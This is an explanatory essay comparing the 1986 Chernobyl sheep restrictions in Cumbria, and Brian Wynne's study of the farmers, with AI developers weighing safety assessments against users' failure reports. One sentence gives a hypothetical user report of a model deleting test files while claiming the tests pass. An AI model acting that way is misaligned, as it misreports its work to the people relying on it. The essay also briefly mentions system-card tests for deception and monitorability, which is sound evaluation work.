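# The Cumbrian sheep farmers and AI safety assessments: weighing expert assurance against users' reports of failure

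## What does a 1986 farming crisis have to do with AI developers?

The Cumbrian sheep farmers are a standard case in the sociology of science. After a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, government scientists gave confident assurances to hill farmers in the Lake District, in north-west England, who turned out to have good reasons for doubt. The sociologist Brian Wynne reconstructed the events in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), using in-depth interviews with the farmers. Companies that build AI models are now in a position a little like that of the scientists. They test a model, judge it sound and publish the judgement, and then people who work with it every day complain that it fails.

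### The episode and its author

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radiocaesium (the radioactive isotopes caesium-134 and caesium-137) out of the passing cloud and onto the British uplands. Scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. Then, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, because the meat exceeded the UK limit of 1,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram. The scientists expected levels to drop below the limit in about three weeks, but they had assumed that caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, and the fells are acid peat. Levels stayed high, and the government extended the ban indefinitely over a smaller area. Some farmers who had followed the scientists' advice to keep their lambs lost their compensation because they had not sold in time. By Wynne's count, the Cumbrian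 zone shrank from about 500 farms to about 150 within three months, then stayed at that size. The last controls ended in 2012.

The ban was justified because the sheep were over the limit, though people sometimes retell this as a story of experts who wrongly restricted farmers who knew better. The mistakes were the reassurances given in May, the three-week forecast, and practical advice that ignored what the farmers knew about grazing animals on open fells.

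Wynne, now an emeritus professor at Lancaster University, took a doctorate in materials science at Cambridge in 1971 and a degree in the sociology of science at Edinburgh in 1977, according to his university staff profile, *Professor Brian Wynne*. He first published on the farmers in a 1989 magazine article, "Sheepfarming After Chernobyl". The 1992 paper followed in the first volume of the journal *Public Understanding of Science*, and he returned to the case in a 1996 book chapter, "May the Sheep Safely Graze?". Very roughly, he concluded that the farmers were judging the scientists' institutions and past conduct as well as the message, and that this was reasonable.

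### The deficit model

That conclusion was a criticism of the deficit model, the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge. On this view, experts can resolve disagreement by explaining their position, and if the first explanation doesn't work, they should give a clearer one.

The usual example is *The Public Understanding of Science*, a report that Britain's national academy of science, the Royal Society, published in 1985, the year before Chernobyl. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall, in a retrospective of the same title written 35 years later, that British scientists felt under attack at the time and that the Society had decided to tackle public ignorance and indifference. The report's committee, led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, argued that hostility or indifference to science weakens a nation's industry, and that an uninformed public is "very vulnerable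 to misleading ideas". It complained that some people seem to want nuclear power plants to carry no risk at all, which is impossible. It noted that a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm from whooping-cough vaccine causes considerable concern, while parents with a known genetic risk will often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having an abnormal child. The committee recommended science lessons for every pupil to the age of 16, more science in the newspapers, and that scientists regard communicating with the public as a duty.

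The label "deficit model" came from the critics, and the committee's position was more careful than it implies. Bodmer and his colleagues counted the methods and limitations of science as part of what people should understand. They denied that wider understanding would automatically produce consensus or make decisions "right". They also conceded that nearly all the published surveys of adults had measured attitudes to science, not understanding of it. Hardly anyone had measured the lack of understanding they wanted to remedy, so they judged it from the opinions of people who submitted evidence and from indirect signs such as parliamentary debates and broadcast audience figures.

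Wynne called this framing "self-defeatingly scientistic". People who disregard a scientific message may understand it but not trust or identify with the body that issued it. If that body then treats them as ignorant, it gives them another reason to distrust it. The Royal Society has moved some way towards this view. Revisiting the Bodmer report after forty years, it described a dramatic shift towards two-way dialogue between researchers and the public, and added that many of the problems of 1985 still feel relevant.

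A developer holds a deficit model of its users if its support team answers every complaint with a guide to writing better prompts. Sometimes the team will be right, because people do give models muddled instructions. The same instruction can also produce a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next, which a newcomer may easily mistake for a decline in the model. But the team is wrong to assume that a user lacks knowledge before anyone has looked at the complaint.

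### What a developer has to go on

A developer's main evidence before release comes from evaluations, which are planned tests of a model's behaviour or ability, usually with fixed tasks and scoring. The developer can run the same evaluations on successive models and compare the scores, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. Developers therefore also ask experts, both staff and outsiders, to use the model by hand and look for faults without a script. Early customers do some of this as well. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it published the result of an automated alignment assessment (a search for behaviour such as deception) and, on the same page, feedback from customers who had run their own tests.

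In an A/B test, the developer gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares how the two groups behave, such as whether they return or how long they stay. With enough users, this can detect quite small differences in real use. But it can only detect differences in what the developer has chosen to measure. The figures look much the same whether a user leaves happy with a true answer or a false one.

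The developer uses all this to form a safety assessment, its official judgement, based on tests, of whether the model is fit to release or keep in use. Large developers publish much of the supporting evidence in a document called a system card. Once a company publishes its judgement for others to rely on, that judgement is also an assurance, in the same sense as the British government's statements of May 1986.

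OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, is a fair example of the type. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, issued a card for the successor models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. The Astra card covers tests with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, health questions, and checks on whether the model deceives users about its coding work. In one section, OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment on traffic from its internal coding agent. Two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, contributed alignment evaluations.

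The card's mental-health tests use simulated users designed to be difficult. Real users appear in the chapter on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), under the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Judging by the heading, OpenAI took cases in which people had flagged an answer and used them as test material, a small example of user reports feeding into an official assessment. The section starts on page 19 and the next chapter starts on page 20, whereas the chapter on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning and conduct runs to nearly thirty pages. Page counts are a poor measure of importance, but they give some idea of where the testing effort went.

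These documents also report unfavorable results. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic described the results of its standard safety evaluations as mixed. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. It did better when Anthropic tested it inside the company's own chat product, where written safety instructions accompany every conversation. Calling an assessment "clean" is therefore a simplification, because in practice the developer has weighed uneven results and decided that the model is good enough.

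After release, developers get evidence directly from users. A user rating is a quick mark of approval or disapproval, such as a thumbs-up. Ratings take almost no effort to give, so developers can collect them in enormous numbers, but they don't describe any failure. A user report describes what went wrong, as in "Since Tuesday it has been deleting my test files and telling me that the tests pass." An engineer can then look at what changed on Tuesday, try to reproduce the deletion, and search for other cases. But the engineer can't work out a failure rate from such reports, because hardly anyone writes in when nothing goes wrong.

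### The question, and three things it can be about

When a developer has assessed a model as sound but its users report that it fails, should the developer trust the assessment, trust the users, or use each to test the other?

The answer depends on what the users are disputing. Suppose a programmer complains that a coding assistant has started dropping instructions halfway through long jobs, that the company must have quietly swapped in a cheaper model, and that the product is now useless. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

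*Whether the failure occurs.* The developer wasn't there when the programmer saw the failure, but may have records of the session and can try to reproduce it. In Cumbria, officials could check for contamination by holding a radiation counter against the live sheep, but the results could change on retesting. A farmer told Wynne that 13 or 14 sheep failed one day, and that only three failed when the official tested them again.

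The programmer is mostly guessing about why the model drops instructions. A cheaper model would explain it, but so would a software fault, a change in the hidden instructions that the company gives the model, or a project that has grown too big. Many Cumbrian farmers suspected that their radiocaesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex and not from Chernobyl, but finding that a sheep was over the limit did not show where the caesium came from.

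Both sides might agree that the assistant drops instructions in one job out of two hundred, yet disagree about whether it matters. The developer calls that rate tolerable. The programmer points out that the failure always comes in the longest job, the one worth paying for. Technical skill doesn't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what the work is for. Similarly, one needs to know the farming year to see why the length of the ban mattered so much to hill farmers. A three-week ban in June was bearable, since hardly any lambs would be ready for sale before late August. An indefinite ban threatened ruin, because the valley grass could not feed both the unsold lambs and the breeding flock.

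Users and developers can each be right about one of these questions and wrong about another. Much of the confusion in public arguments over whether a model has "got worse" comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to all three.

### Who has made the comparison before

A few people have carried Wynne's farmers into writing about AI, all of them recently and none with quite this question in mind.

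The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman has connected the Cumbrian case to AI at the greatest length. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) compares Cumbria with the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat hit by fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 while it was outside the announced danger zone. Waldman is concerned with who advises governments on technology, and asks whether a computer science degree entitles someone to priority when officials make AI policy. Waldman argues that such policy needs several kinds of expertise, including lay expertise, and more caution about what can't be quantified. Waldman also searched a large legal database for earlier discussions and found sixteen articles that mention the Lucky Dragon and none on the Cumbrian sheep.

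*The Physicist and the Shepherd*, a companion paper by Waldman, names the governance of AI as its subject in its abstract. The abstract also shows how retellings tend to make the case neater than it was. In its version, the physicists forecast three weeks, the farmers forecast years, and the farmers turn out to be right. One farmer Wynne interviewed claimed much less. His theory was "we don't know", and he complained that the scientists kept rushing to conclusions when they should have waited.

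Sam Illingworth, a professor of critical AI literacy at Edinburgh Napier University, uses the Cumbrian case to criticise the deficit model in AI education. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Training Is Built on a Model That Failed Forty Years Ago*, compares Cumbria to workplace courses in which senior staff decide what everyone else needs to know and never ask what those people have already worked out for themselves. Illingworth argues that a nurse who works with a diagnostic tool understands things about clinical judgement that its developers do not. A later piece, Illingworth (2026), in *Slow AI*, extends the point to distrust of AI in general, which institutions tend to treat as a shortage of information, but adds that the lesson of Cumbria was never that local knowledge is always right. LaRosa (2026), in *Curated information frameworks and the Governance of artificial intelligence*, argues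 that communities whose land, labour and knowledge are bound up with AI systems should have authority over how those systems are governed, and objects to ranking scientific expertise above what farmers know from experience.

Waldman is writing about advice to governments and Illingworth about education and trust. Neither discusses a developer who has good test results but also many complaints from users. Applying Wynne's case to that developer is an argument by analogy, with no established research programme behind it, so each point of comparison needs to be justified. Some differences are obvious. The farmers were a settled community of specialists who had learned a craft over generations, while a chatbot's users may be anyone. In Cumbria, both sides could also hold a counter to a sheep and compare the reading with the limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, whereas for many complaints about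 AI models nobody has yet agreed what to measure.

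## Why did the official caesium forecast fail?

Officials in June 1986 knew how quickly a lamb gets rid of radiocaesium, but they wrongly assumed that lambs on the fells would soon stop eating more of it. A ban meant to last three weeks lasted almost 26 years for some farms.

### From the storms to the indefinite ban

Thunderstorms brought the fallout down from 2 to 4 May 1986, and again on 7 May. The radiation-protection specialist Anne Nisbet, in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026), describes the government's response in the first weeks as "bland assurances" that there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found 1,500 Bq/kg in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, 50% above the limit.

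The ministry imposed no restrictions for another five weeks. In early June a junior minister, Peggy Fenner, gave part of the reason in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1986). Radiocaesium was generally low, she wrote, and the hill sheep and lambs with higher readings were not yet ready for slaughter. Michael Jopling, the agriculture minister, gave the same explanation in Hansard on 27 June, saying that the high readings of mid-May had come only from young lambs that would not reach the market until the autumn. He acted when new results showed that some lambs with higher levels were already going to market. Officials therefore seem to have been relying on the caesium clearing in time well before anyone announced a forecast.

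Jopling announced the ban to the House of Commons on 20 June, according to Hansard. It covered south-west Cumbria and parts of north Wales and was to last 21 days. He said the levels "will diminish before the animals are marketed" and that he would shrink the restricted areas once monitoring confirmed "the expected fall". He said more than once that nobody need worry about the food in the shops. Scotland followed on 24 June, when the Scottish Secretary reported five readings over 1,000 Bq/kg from young lambs, according to Hansard.

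For a fortnight it looked as though Jopling might be right. According to Hansard, on 3 July he reported "an encouraging reduction" in parts of Cumbria, lifted restrictions on more than 1,200 holdings there and kept them on the rest for three more weeks. But readings were much higher in Copeland, in western Cumbria. Hansard also has a list of the highest readings, which another minister gave to Parliament that December. It shows three sheep in Copeland at 3,238, 3,572 and 3,665 Bq/kg on 2 July, the last day of the data that had encouraged Jopling. A sheep tested there on 12 July was at 3,691.

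On 24 July Jopling freed another 280 Cumbrian holdings from restrictions. He wrote in an answer in Hansard that the other farms would stay restricted until tests showed that caesium had fallen to acceptable levels, and this time he gave no date. From 18 August a scheme called Mark and Release let hill farmers sell some of their stock. Inspectors tested each live sheep and used indelible paint to mark the ones that failed. A farmer could move or sell a marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter it until it passed a later test.

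### How many farms

The controls originally covered 9,800 holdings and more than 4 million sheep, according to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, which later took over the controls from the ministry. Nisbet's figures for each nation add up to almost exactly that.

| | Farms | Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1,670 | 867,000 |
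| Wales | 5,100 | 2,000,000 |
| Scotland | 2,900 | 1,358,000 |
| Northern Ireland | 122 | 53,000 |
| Total | 9,792 | 4,278,000 |

This was about a fifth of all the sheep in the United Kingdom. The total number of farms may not be right for any single day. Chaplow, Beresford and Barnett (2014), in *Post Chernobyl surveys of radiocaesium in soil, vegetation, wildlife and fungi*, give 2,144 farms for Scotland and say the restrictions in Northern Ireland began only in 1987. With their Scottish figure, the total is about 9,000 farms.

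Wynne gives a much lower number, "over four thousand" British farms, and about 500 in Cumbria. He was most likely using a count from a few weeks later. The releases of 3 July left at most 470 of the 1,670 English holdings under restriction. On the same day, according to Hansard, the government freed about 1,000 holdings in north Wales, which left about 4,100. The total is a little over 4,500, without Scotland, and the English part is close to Wynne's 500. This is an inference from the dates, but it accounts for both of his figures. It also means that the often-repeated fall from 500 Cumbrian farms to 150 leaves out the largest release. Of the 1,200 holdings freed in Cumbria, only 549 kept sheep.

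The quick releases probably helped to keep the forecast credible, because restrictions ended within weeks over most of the restricted area. Progress then stopped, and England still had 150 restricted holdings in October 1987, according to Hansard (1987). A table in Hansard (1991) shows that the number in Wales fell to 315 by January 1987 and then rose to 416 a year later, because officials had to put some farms back under restriction.

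### How a lamb loses caesium

The concentration of radiocaesium in a lamb's meat halves about every 12 days if the animal takes in no more. Write *C* for the concentration in Bq/kg, *I* for the amount that each day's grazing adds to a kilogram of meat, and *k* for the rate at which the lamb gets rid of what it has. Then

*dC/dt = I − kC*

The left-hand side is the rate at which the concentration changes. With a half-life of 12 days, *k* is ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058, so the lamb loses a little under 6% of its caesium each day.

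Suppose first that the grass is clean, so *I* is zero. After *t* days the concentration is its starting value multiplied by 2^(−*t*/12). Meat at 1,500 Bq/kg falls below 1,000 in 7 days and reaches about 450 in 21. On this assumption three weeks was fairly cautious, since even a sheep that started at 3,300 would have fallen below the limit by then. The most contaminated Copeland sheep would have needed less than two more days.

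If the grass stays contaminated, the concentration moves towards *I/k*, the level at which the lamb takes in as much caesium each day as it loses, and stays there however long the farmer waits. A daily intake of 87 Bq for each kilogram of meat keeps a lamb at 1,500 Bq/kg, and any steady intake above 58 Bq keeps it over the limit of 1,000 Bq/kg. If the intake halves from 87 Bq, the lamb falls below the limit in 19 days, compared with 7 on clean grass.

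So a sheep's contamination follows that of its grazing, a few weeks behind. Researchers working on one farm in west Cumbria from July 1986 found that radiocaesium in the sheep declined when the flock came down to the enclosed pastures and rose again when it returned to the open fell. The same effect made Mark and Release workable, because a marked sheep that went to a clean lowland farm soon lost its caesium. The forecasters had a good value for *k* but not for *I*, which depends on how caesium behaves in the soil.

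### Clay and peat

In clay soil, caesium lodges between the layers of certain mineral crystals, which hold it so tightly that plant roots can take up very little. Rain deposits fallout on the standing grass and then washes it into the ground, where the clay traps it, so the new grass grows fairly clean. On such soil, the lambs would have been contaminated only "on a one-pass basis", in Wynne's phrase.

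Acid peat contains much less clay. Its organic matter holds caesium mainly by ion exchange, in which charged atoms on its surface swap places with others in the soil water, and roots can take up caesium held this way. Rain doesn't wash the caesium out of their reach. Bocock (1981), in *Radionuclides in Terrestrial Ecosystems*, cites an experiment on several British soils, one of them a peat, in which 51 to 75% of the added caesium was still in the top five centimetres after almost five years. Caesium-137, the more abundant of the two isotopes, also decays slowly, taking 30 years to lose half its activity. Grass on the fell therefore kept taking up caesium and passing it to the sheep.

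Field evidence for this built up over the next few years. In 1987 researchers returned to 96 sites in and around the restricted areas of north Wales and Cumbria where they had sampled vegetation the year before. Chaplow and colleagues report that the sites where radiocaesium had declined least had organic soils. A later survey, in 1989 and 1990, covered three areas in the south-west of the Cumbrian zone. Between 30 and 60% of the caesium-137 there was older than Chernobyl, most of it from nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. Researchers used the ratio of the two caesium isotopes to distinguish this older caesium from Chernobyl's, and found that grass took up old and new caesium about equally well. Caesium that had been in the ground for decades was still getting into plants, so three weeks was too short for the soil to lock up the caesium from Chernobyl.

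Peat does lock up some caesium. *Radiocesium Fixation Dynamics* (Absalom, 1995) describes an experiment in which researchers contaminated five peat soils and one mineral soil, all from Cumbria, and followed them for 709 days. The peats fixed large amounts of caesium, though less than the mineral soil did.

A made-up example gives an idea of how much the soil can matter. Suppose that over three years the herbage's uptake of caesium falls by 77% on a mineral soil and by only 17% on a highly organic one. If the decline is exponential, one can work out a half-life from the fraction that remains:

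half-life = 3 years × ln 2 / ln(1 / fraction remaining)

The half-life is about 1.4 years on the mineral soil, with 0.23 remaining, and about 11 years on the organic soil, with 0.83 remaining. The forecasters used 12 days, the half-life of caesium in the sheep, but they needed the half-life of its supply from the pasture.

The difference is very large for the worst readings, such as 3,691 Bq/kg. Grazing that keeps a sheep at that level would keep it below 1,000 Bq/kg after less than three years on the mineral soil, but only after about 21 years on the organic soil. The two percentages are assumptions, not measurements, but they show how a slow decline in the caesium supply could keep a farm under restriction for decades.

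### Could officials have known?

The advice that the ministry received was based on lowland farmland, as were the grass and soil measurements from May 1986 that seemed to show the problem going away. According to *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, a later overview, radioactive iodine was decaying there and clay particles were binding the caesium.

Better information was available, some of it from within Cumbria. The Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a public research body, had a station at Grange-over-Sands, just south of the Lake District fells. K. L. Bocock, who worked there, wrote the 1981 review of how radioactive substances move through soil, plants and animals, particularly in north-west England. The Department of the Environment paid for it. Bocock wrote that plants absorb considerably more caesium from organic soils than from mineral ones. In Swedish pot experiments,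 rape grown in peat had about 40 times as much caesium as rape grown in loam, sand or clay. Milk from farms on organic soils had up to five times as much as milk from farms on clay. In tests on soils from permanent grassland in Britain, rye-grass took up more caesium as organic matter increased, and the two were very closely correlated.

Some scientists had studied the chemical mobility of caesium in peaty soils, and a British government department had paid for a summary of their results five years before the accident. This counts against a detail in Wynne's account. Wynne wrote that scientists had examined these soils only for physical properties, such as erosion and the depth to which substances leach.

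An official who read the review quickly might still have been reassured. Bocock also wrote that the minerals illite and chlorite hold caesium very strongly, and that they make up the finest mineral particles in the soils of north-west England. The review also contained no measured rate of decline for a Cumbrian fell. During the weapons tests of the 1950s and 1960s, British scientists had studied fallout on farmland intensively but had paid little attention to upland grazing.

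There was also evidence from outside Britain and Sweden. Radioecologists knew before 1986 that caesium stays available to plants in the peat bogs of Polissya, the marshy region where Chernobyl lies.

The ministry was already working with the institute that had published the 1981 review. In May and June 1986 the institute's fieldworkers clipped grass at 318 sites across Great Britain, and the institute used the samples to draw the first national map of the fallout. In his statement of 20 June, recorded in Hansard, Jopling thanked the institute for helping the ministry identify the affected areas. So the ministry was using local ecologists to find out where the caesium had landed, but lowland chemistry to predict how long it would stay. The same day Brynmor John, replying for the opposition, asked who would pay for the testing and said he understood that the contamination "may occur and continue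 for many years". Jopling answered the question about charges but did not address how long the contamination might last.

The error was partly avoidable. Nobody in June 1986 could have calculated that some farms would stay restricted until 2012, but the published work was enough to rule out a confident three-week forecast for acid peat. Officials could have told farmers that lambs would lose their caesium quickly on clean pasture, but that nobody yet knew when the fells would be clean.

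By February 1988 the ministry had become much more careful. Landowners were citing a report that claimed only erosion could reduce the caesium in soil. A minister dismissed the claim in Hansard (1988) because it was based on a study of silt loam in the United States, which had no bearing on "our upland peaty soils". He added that officials had been "careful not to make premature predictions", although they had made a well-known one in 1986.

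### Were the restrictions themselves a mistake?

The restrictions were justified in 1986. By 10 July that year, according to Hansard, tests had found 54 sheep in England and 68 in Wales above 1,000 Bq/kg, although 20 of the Welsh animals were lambs that scientists had picked out for study. If ministers had trusted the forecast and imposed no ban, those sheep could have gone for meat. The controls also worked. In 1989 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses that took sheep from the restricted areas, and Nisbet reports that they found none over the limit.

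The 1,000 Bq/kg limit came from a European group of experts. Wearne explains that it was meant to keep down the total radiation dose a person might get from eating a lot of contaminated meat, and that a small amount of meat above the limit was not necessarily dangerous. The limit made good sense while large numbers of sheep exceeded it, but much less once hardly any did.

The government nevertheless kept applying the limit to individual animals. A minister said that restrictions would have to stay while there were sheep above it (Hansard, 1989). Officials generally released a farm only if every sheep in the flock passed a test in summer, when levels are highest, two years running. Field (2011) explains in *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas* that inspectors set the pass mark cautiously, so that a sheep that passed had at most a 1 in 40 chance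 of being over the limit, which meant that most of the sheep that failed were probably under it.

A rule based on the most contaminated sheep in a flock is a poor guide to the dose people get from eating the meat. Over a year a person eats meat from many sheep, so the dose depends mostly on the flock's average level. As Field points out, a farm with a fairly high average and no sheep over the limit can give its customers a larger dose than a farm with a low average and a few sheep over the limit. Under the old rule, officials would have released the first farm and not the second.

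Field, who worked for the Food Standards Agency, set out to calculate the dose directly. In the summers of 2010 and 2011, inspectors tested sheep within a day or two of their coming off the hill, before cleaner pasture could bring their levels down. Only four of 78 farms had any sheep above 1,000 Bq/kg, and on each of those four, no more than 2.5% of the animals exceeded that level. The highest reading was 1,433 Bq/kg. The agency then worked out the yearly dose to a heavy consumer who eats 20 kilograms of sheep meat a year, buys all of it from one restricted farm and tends to get the more contaminated animals. The dose, measured in millisieverts, a unit that takes account of the harm radiation may do, ranged from less than 0.05 to 0.21 depending on the farm, and averaged less than 0.09 across farms. An ordinary shopper's dose would have been lower still, because these figures are for heavy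 consumers.

For comparison, the European limit on a member of the public's radiation dose from planned activities, such as running nuclear sites, is 1 millisievert a year. Field also calculated that the same heavy consumer would have received 0.26 millisieverts if all the meat had been exactly at the 1,000 Bq/kg limit. At that ratio, the meat would have had to average about 3,850 Bq/kg over the year to give that person 1 millisievert.

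By then inspectors were testing about 75,000 sheep a year in north Wales and failing fewer than one in 200, and no Cumbrian sheep had failed for several years. Testing cost the agency around £320,000 a year, according to Wearne. Farmers received £1.30 for each sheep they gathered for testing, the same as in 1986.

In 1986 officials expected the caesium to go away sooner than it did. Later they made the opposite mistake and kept up controls that by then protected almost no one. It is harder to say when the controls should have ended, because the case for them weakened gradually and the international guidance that favoured looking at actual doses dates from 2007 and after. The government also had a reason to be cautious with food. BSE, or mad cow disease, had emerged soon after the controls began, and shoppers had lost much of their confidence in British meat.

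When the agency proposed lifting the last restrictions, 327 farms in north Wales and 8 in Cumbria were still restricted. Several farmers, mostly Welsh, objected. They accepted that the meat was safe. But a few sheep over 1,000 Bq/kg might now reach the shops, and the farmers feared that customers who had heard for 26 years that this was the limit would stop buying Welsh lamb. The board still approved the change, and the controls ended on 1 June 2012.

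## What did the farmers get right, and what did they get wrong?

The farmers were right about nearly everything to do with grass and sheep. They were partly right about where the caesium came from, and they don't seem to have made the long-range forecast that some writers credit them with.

Most of the evidence for what the farmers said comes from Wynne, whose team carried out more than 50 interviews, each an hour or two long, with farmers, farmers' wives, ministry officials, scientists and others. The project ran from 1987 to 1989, so many of the farmers were describing the summer of 1986 with hindsight. Wynne writes that "many" farmers held a view but doesn't say how many.

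### Grass and straw

Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs a little longer on the valley pastures, which were cleaner than the fells, while their caesium levels fell. Farmers replied that there wasn't enough grass. One said the valley pasture would "be reduced to a desert in days".

The advice was sound as radiation science. *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem* (Howard and Beresford, 1989) suggested that changes in husbandry would reduce the number of lambs leaving the area over the limit. The idea was also familiar in hill farming. *The radioecological consequences for lowland pastures used to fatten upland sheep* (Crout, Beresford and Howard, 1991) describes moving lambs to lowland pasture before slaughter as the usual practice in the affected parts of Cumbria, and Nisbet says the fattening normally took three weeks.

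But a hill farm has very little of this grass, and farmers make it last by selling lambs a few at a time. One farmer explained to Wynne that when twenty lambs are sold, the next twenty fatten faster because they have more to eat. If the farmer keeps them all, they eat the pasture bare. The ewes then have too little to eat before mating, and fewer lambs are born the next year. This farmer said the ministry's people "just couldn't grasp that".

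The farmers were right about the problem, and the government soon acted on it. Nisbet says the government introduced the Mark and Release scheme in August 1986 because of overgrazing. The official advice worked well for some lowland farmers, who had spare grass. They bought marked sheep cheaply, waited for the caesium to clear and sold them at a good profit.

The straw was a smaller matter, but it did the officials a lot of harm. One of them said he expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed, and mentioned straw. A farmer told Wynne that he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw as fodder. He was exaggerating a little, since sheep will eat some straw and farmers elsewhere give it to housed ewes along with richer food, but it has too little nourishment to fatten a lamb. The mention of straw made hill farmers ask "what do this lot know about anything?",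 even though the official was right that clean feed would bring the caesium down.

### The bentonite trial

Bentonite is a clay mineral that binds caesium. Animals absorb less caesium from their gut when farmers mix bentonite into their feed, and scientists wanted to know whether spreading it on pasture would work too. According to Wynne, the scientists fenced off plots on a fellside, spread a different amount of bentonite on each, left some ground untreated for comparison, and tested the sheep on each plot at intervals. The farmers objected that fell sheep are used to roaming over open land, without even fences between farms. They said penned sheep would "waste", or lose condition, and ruin the experiment.

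It was a good objection, because a sheep in poor condition may eat less and so take in less caesium, and its readings could then fall regardless of the bentonite. The untreated plot deals with part of the problem, since those sheep are fenced in too, but it can't show that sheep on the open fell would respond in the same way. This is a question of external validity, or whether a result found under one set of conditions holds under others.

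Wynne writes that the scientists ignored the farmers and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given. The scientists' own results complicate this account. *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* (Beresford, Lamb and colleagues, 1989) reports that caesium in the sheep fell whether 80 grams of bentonite per square metre was spread once or repeatedly. But the ewes on the repeatedly treated pasture ate 39% less herbage and lost 18% of their body weight.

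Some of the sheep did waste, but the scientists reported wasting in the ewes that got the most bentonite. If the fence had been the whole cause, the ewes on untreated pasture should have wasted just as badly. Wynne knew the paper and complains in a note that it leaves out the possible effect of fencing. The two causes may well have worked together, since penned sheep can't walk away from clay-covered grass as sheep on the open fell can.

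The trial wasn't worthless either. Beresford and colleagues used it to work out transfer coefficients, which relate the caesium in an animal's meat to the amount it eats each day:

*transfer coefficient = concentration in meat (Bq/kg) / daily intake (Bq per day)*

On untreated pasture, the coefficient was 0.33 days per kilogram for ewes and 1.61 for lambs. A lamb would therefore reach the limit of 1,000 Bq/kg by taking in about 620 Bq a day, and a ewe by taking in about 3,000. The single treatment left the coefficient unchanged, so the treated sheep had less caesium because they took less in, not because they absorbed a smaller share of it.

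It is also unclear whether the scientists ever heard the objection. In the 1992 paper, the farmers point out the problem and the scientists ignore them. In *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (Wynne, 2004), the Spanish translation of "May the Sheep Safely Graze?", the farmers remark on it among themselves. If so, the scientists' fault was not asking. The farmers' warning was sensible either way, but the evidence that it came true is weaker than Wynne makes it sound.

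### Differences within a valley

Scientists often gave a single value for an area covering many farms or even several valleys. The farmers said that ground, weather and farming methods differed between neighbours and even within one farm. "They think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe," one complained to Wynne, after explaining the differences within his own small valley. Farmers also knew which parts of the open fell their sheep grazed, and Wynne says the scientists who tested the animals ignored this.

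Later research supported the farmers. On the farm that Howard and Beresford studied, caesium-137 in the fell vegetation declined over the study period, yet ewes on the fell had higher levels in the summer of 1987 than in the autumn of 1986, so a falling average in the vegetation was a poor guide to levels in the sheep. In the bentonite trial, individual animals also differed widely in how much they ate. Chaplow and colleagues describe how, by 1992, six years into the restrictions, scientists were sampling soil and vegetation at 80 to 100 points on each of three Cumbrian farms to support research into why sheep in the same flock had such different caesium levels.

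### What the farmers saw of the testing

The farmer who saw 13 or 14 failed sheep drop to three on retesting also told Wynne that they had once tested 500 in a day, between 10.30 and about six. That is 54 seconds a sheep if they took no breaks. The inspector had to hold the counter against the animal's backside, and "sheep do jump about a bit". Farmers who helped with the testing noticed that a reading could change with the way the inspector held the counter. It could also change with the figure the inspector subtracted for background radiation.

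The retest doesn't show that the counter was useless. Radioactive decay is random, so a short count comes out too high for some sheep and too low for others. Some sheep fail only because their count came out too high, and most of those will pass a second time. If the inspector retests only the failures, the number of failures can't go up. Even a working counter would produce some of the drop from 13 or 14 failures to three if many of the sheep were near the pass mark.

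But retesting also gives a sheep that really is over the limit a second chance to pass. If such a sheep has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one test, it has nearly a 1 in 20 chance of passing at least one of two. The farmer said only that it "makes you wonder a bit", which was fair, because the readings were less certain than the official statements that relied on them.

### Was the caesium from Sellafield?

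Sellafield, the nuclear site formerly called Windscale, stands on the coast below the fells. In 1957 one of its reactors caught fire, burned for days and spread iodine and caesium over much the same hills as Chernobyl did later. Farmers nearby had to pour their milk away for several weeks. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they didn't believe the scientists about 1986, many of them talked about the 1957 fire, which the interviewers at first mistook for a digression. The authorities had been secretive about the fire, and the farmers saw no reason to believe them this time.

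The farmers also had newer grievances. In 1983 a television documentary reported an excess of childhood leukaemia near the Sellafield plant. An official inquiry confirmed the excess but could not say what caused it, and the plant's operators turned out to have misled the inquiry, perhaps by accident, about how much radioactivity they had discharged. Then in 1986 the restricted zone shrank to a crescent of fells close to the plant. One farmer joked that the plant must have drawn in the Chernobyl fallout "like a magnet". Another had noticed that the worst spots were where steam from the cooling towers met the hillside. Steam is not evidence of caesium, but Wynne points out that scientists think low cloud and mist can leave heavy deposits on high ground.

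The first national map of the fallout showed very high levels in west Cumbria, in places higher than the rainfall would lead one to expect. The *Guardian* printed the map on 25 July 1986, and Wynne says that the director of the laboratory that made it had been under pressure not to publish.

Measurements from before Chernobyl could have settled the matter. An MP who raised Sellafield in the Commons on 24 July asked whether anyone had measured radioactivity in meat from animals killed before the accident, and said the point "must be nailed down firmly" (Hansard, 1986). Farmers asked the ministry for older readings from the fells. It first referred them to a document that contained only results from after Chernobyl, then to older results from the coastal strip.

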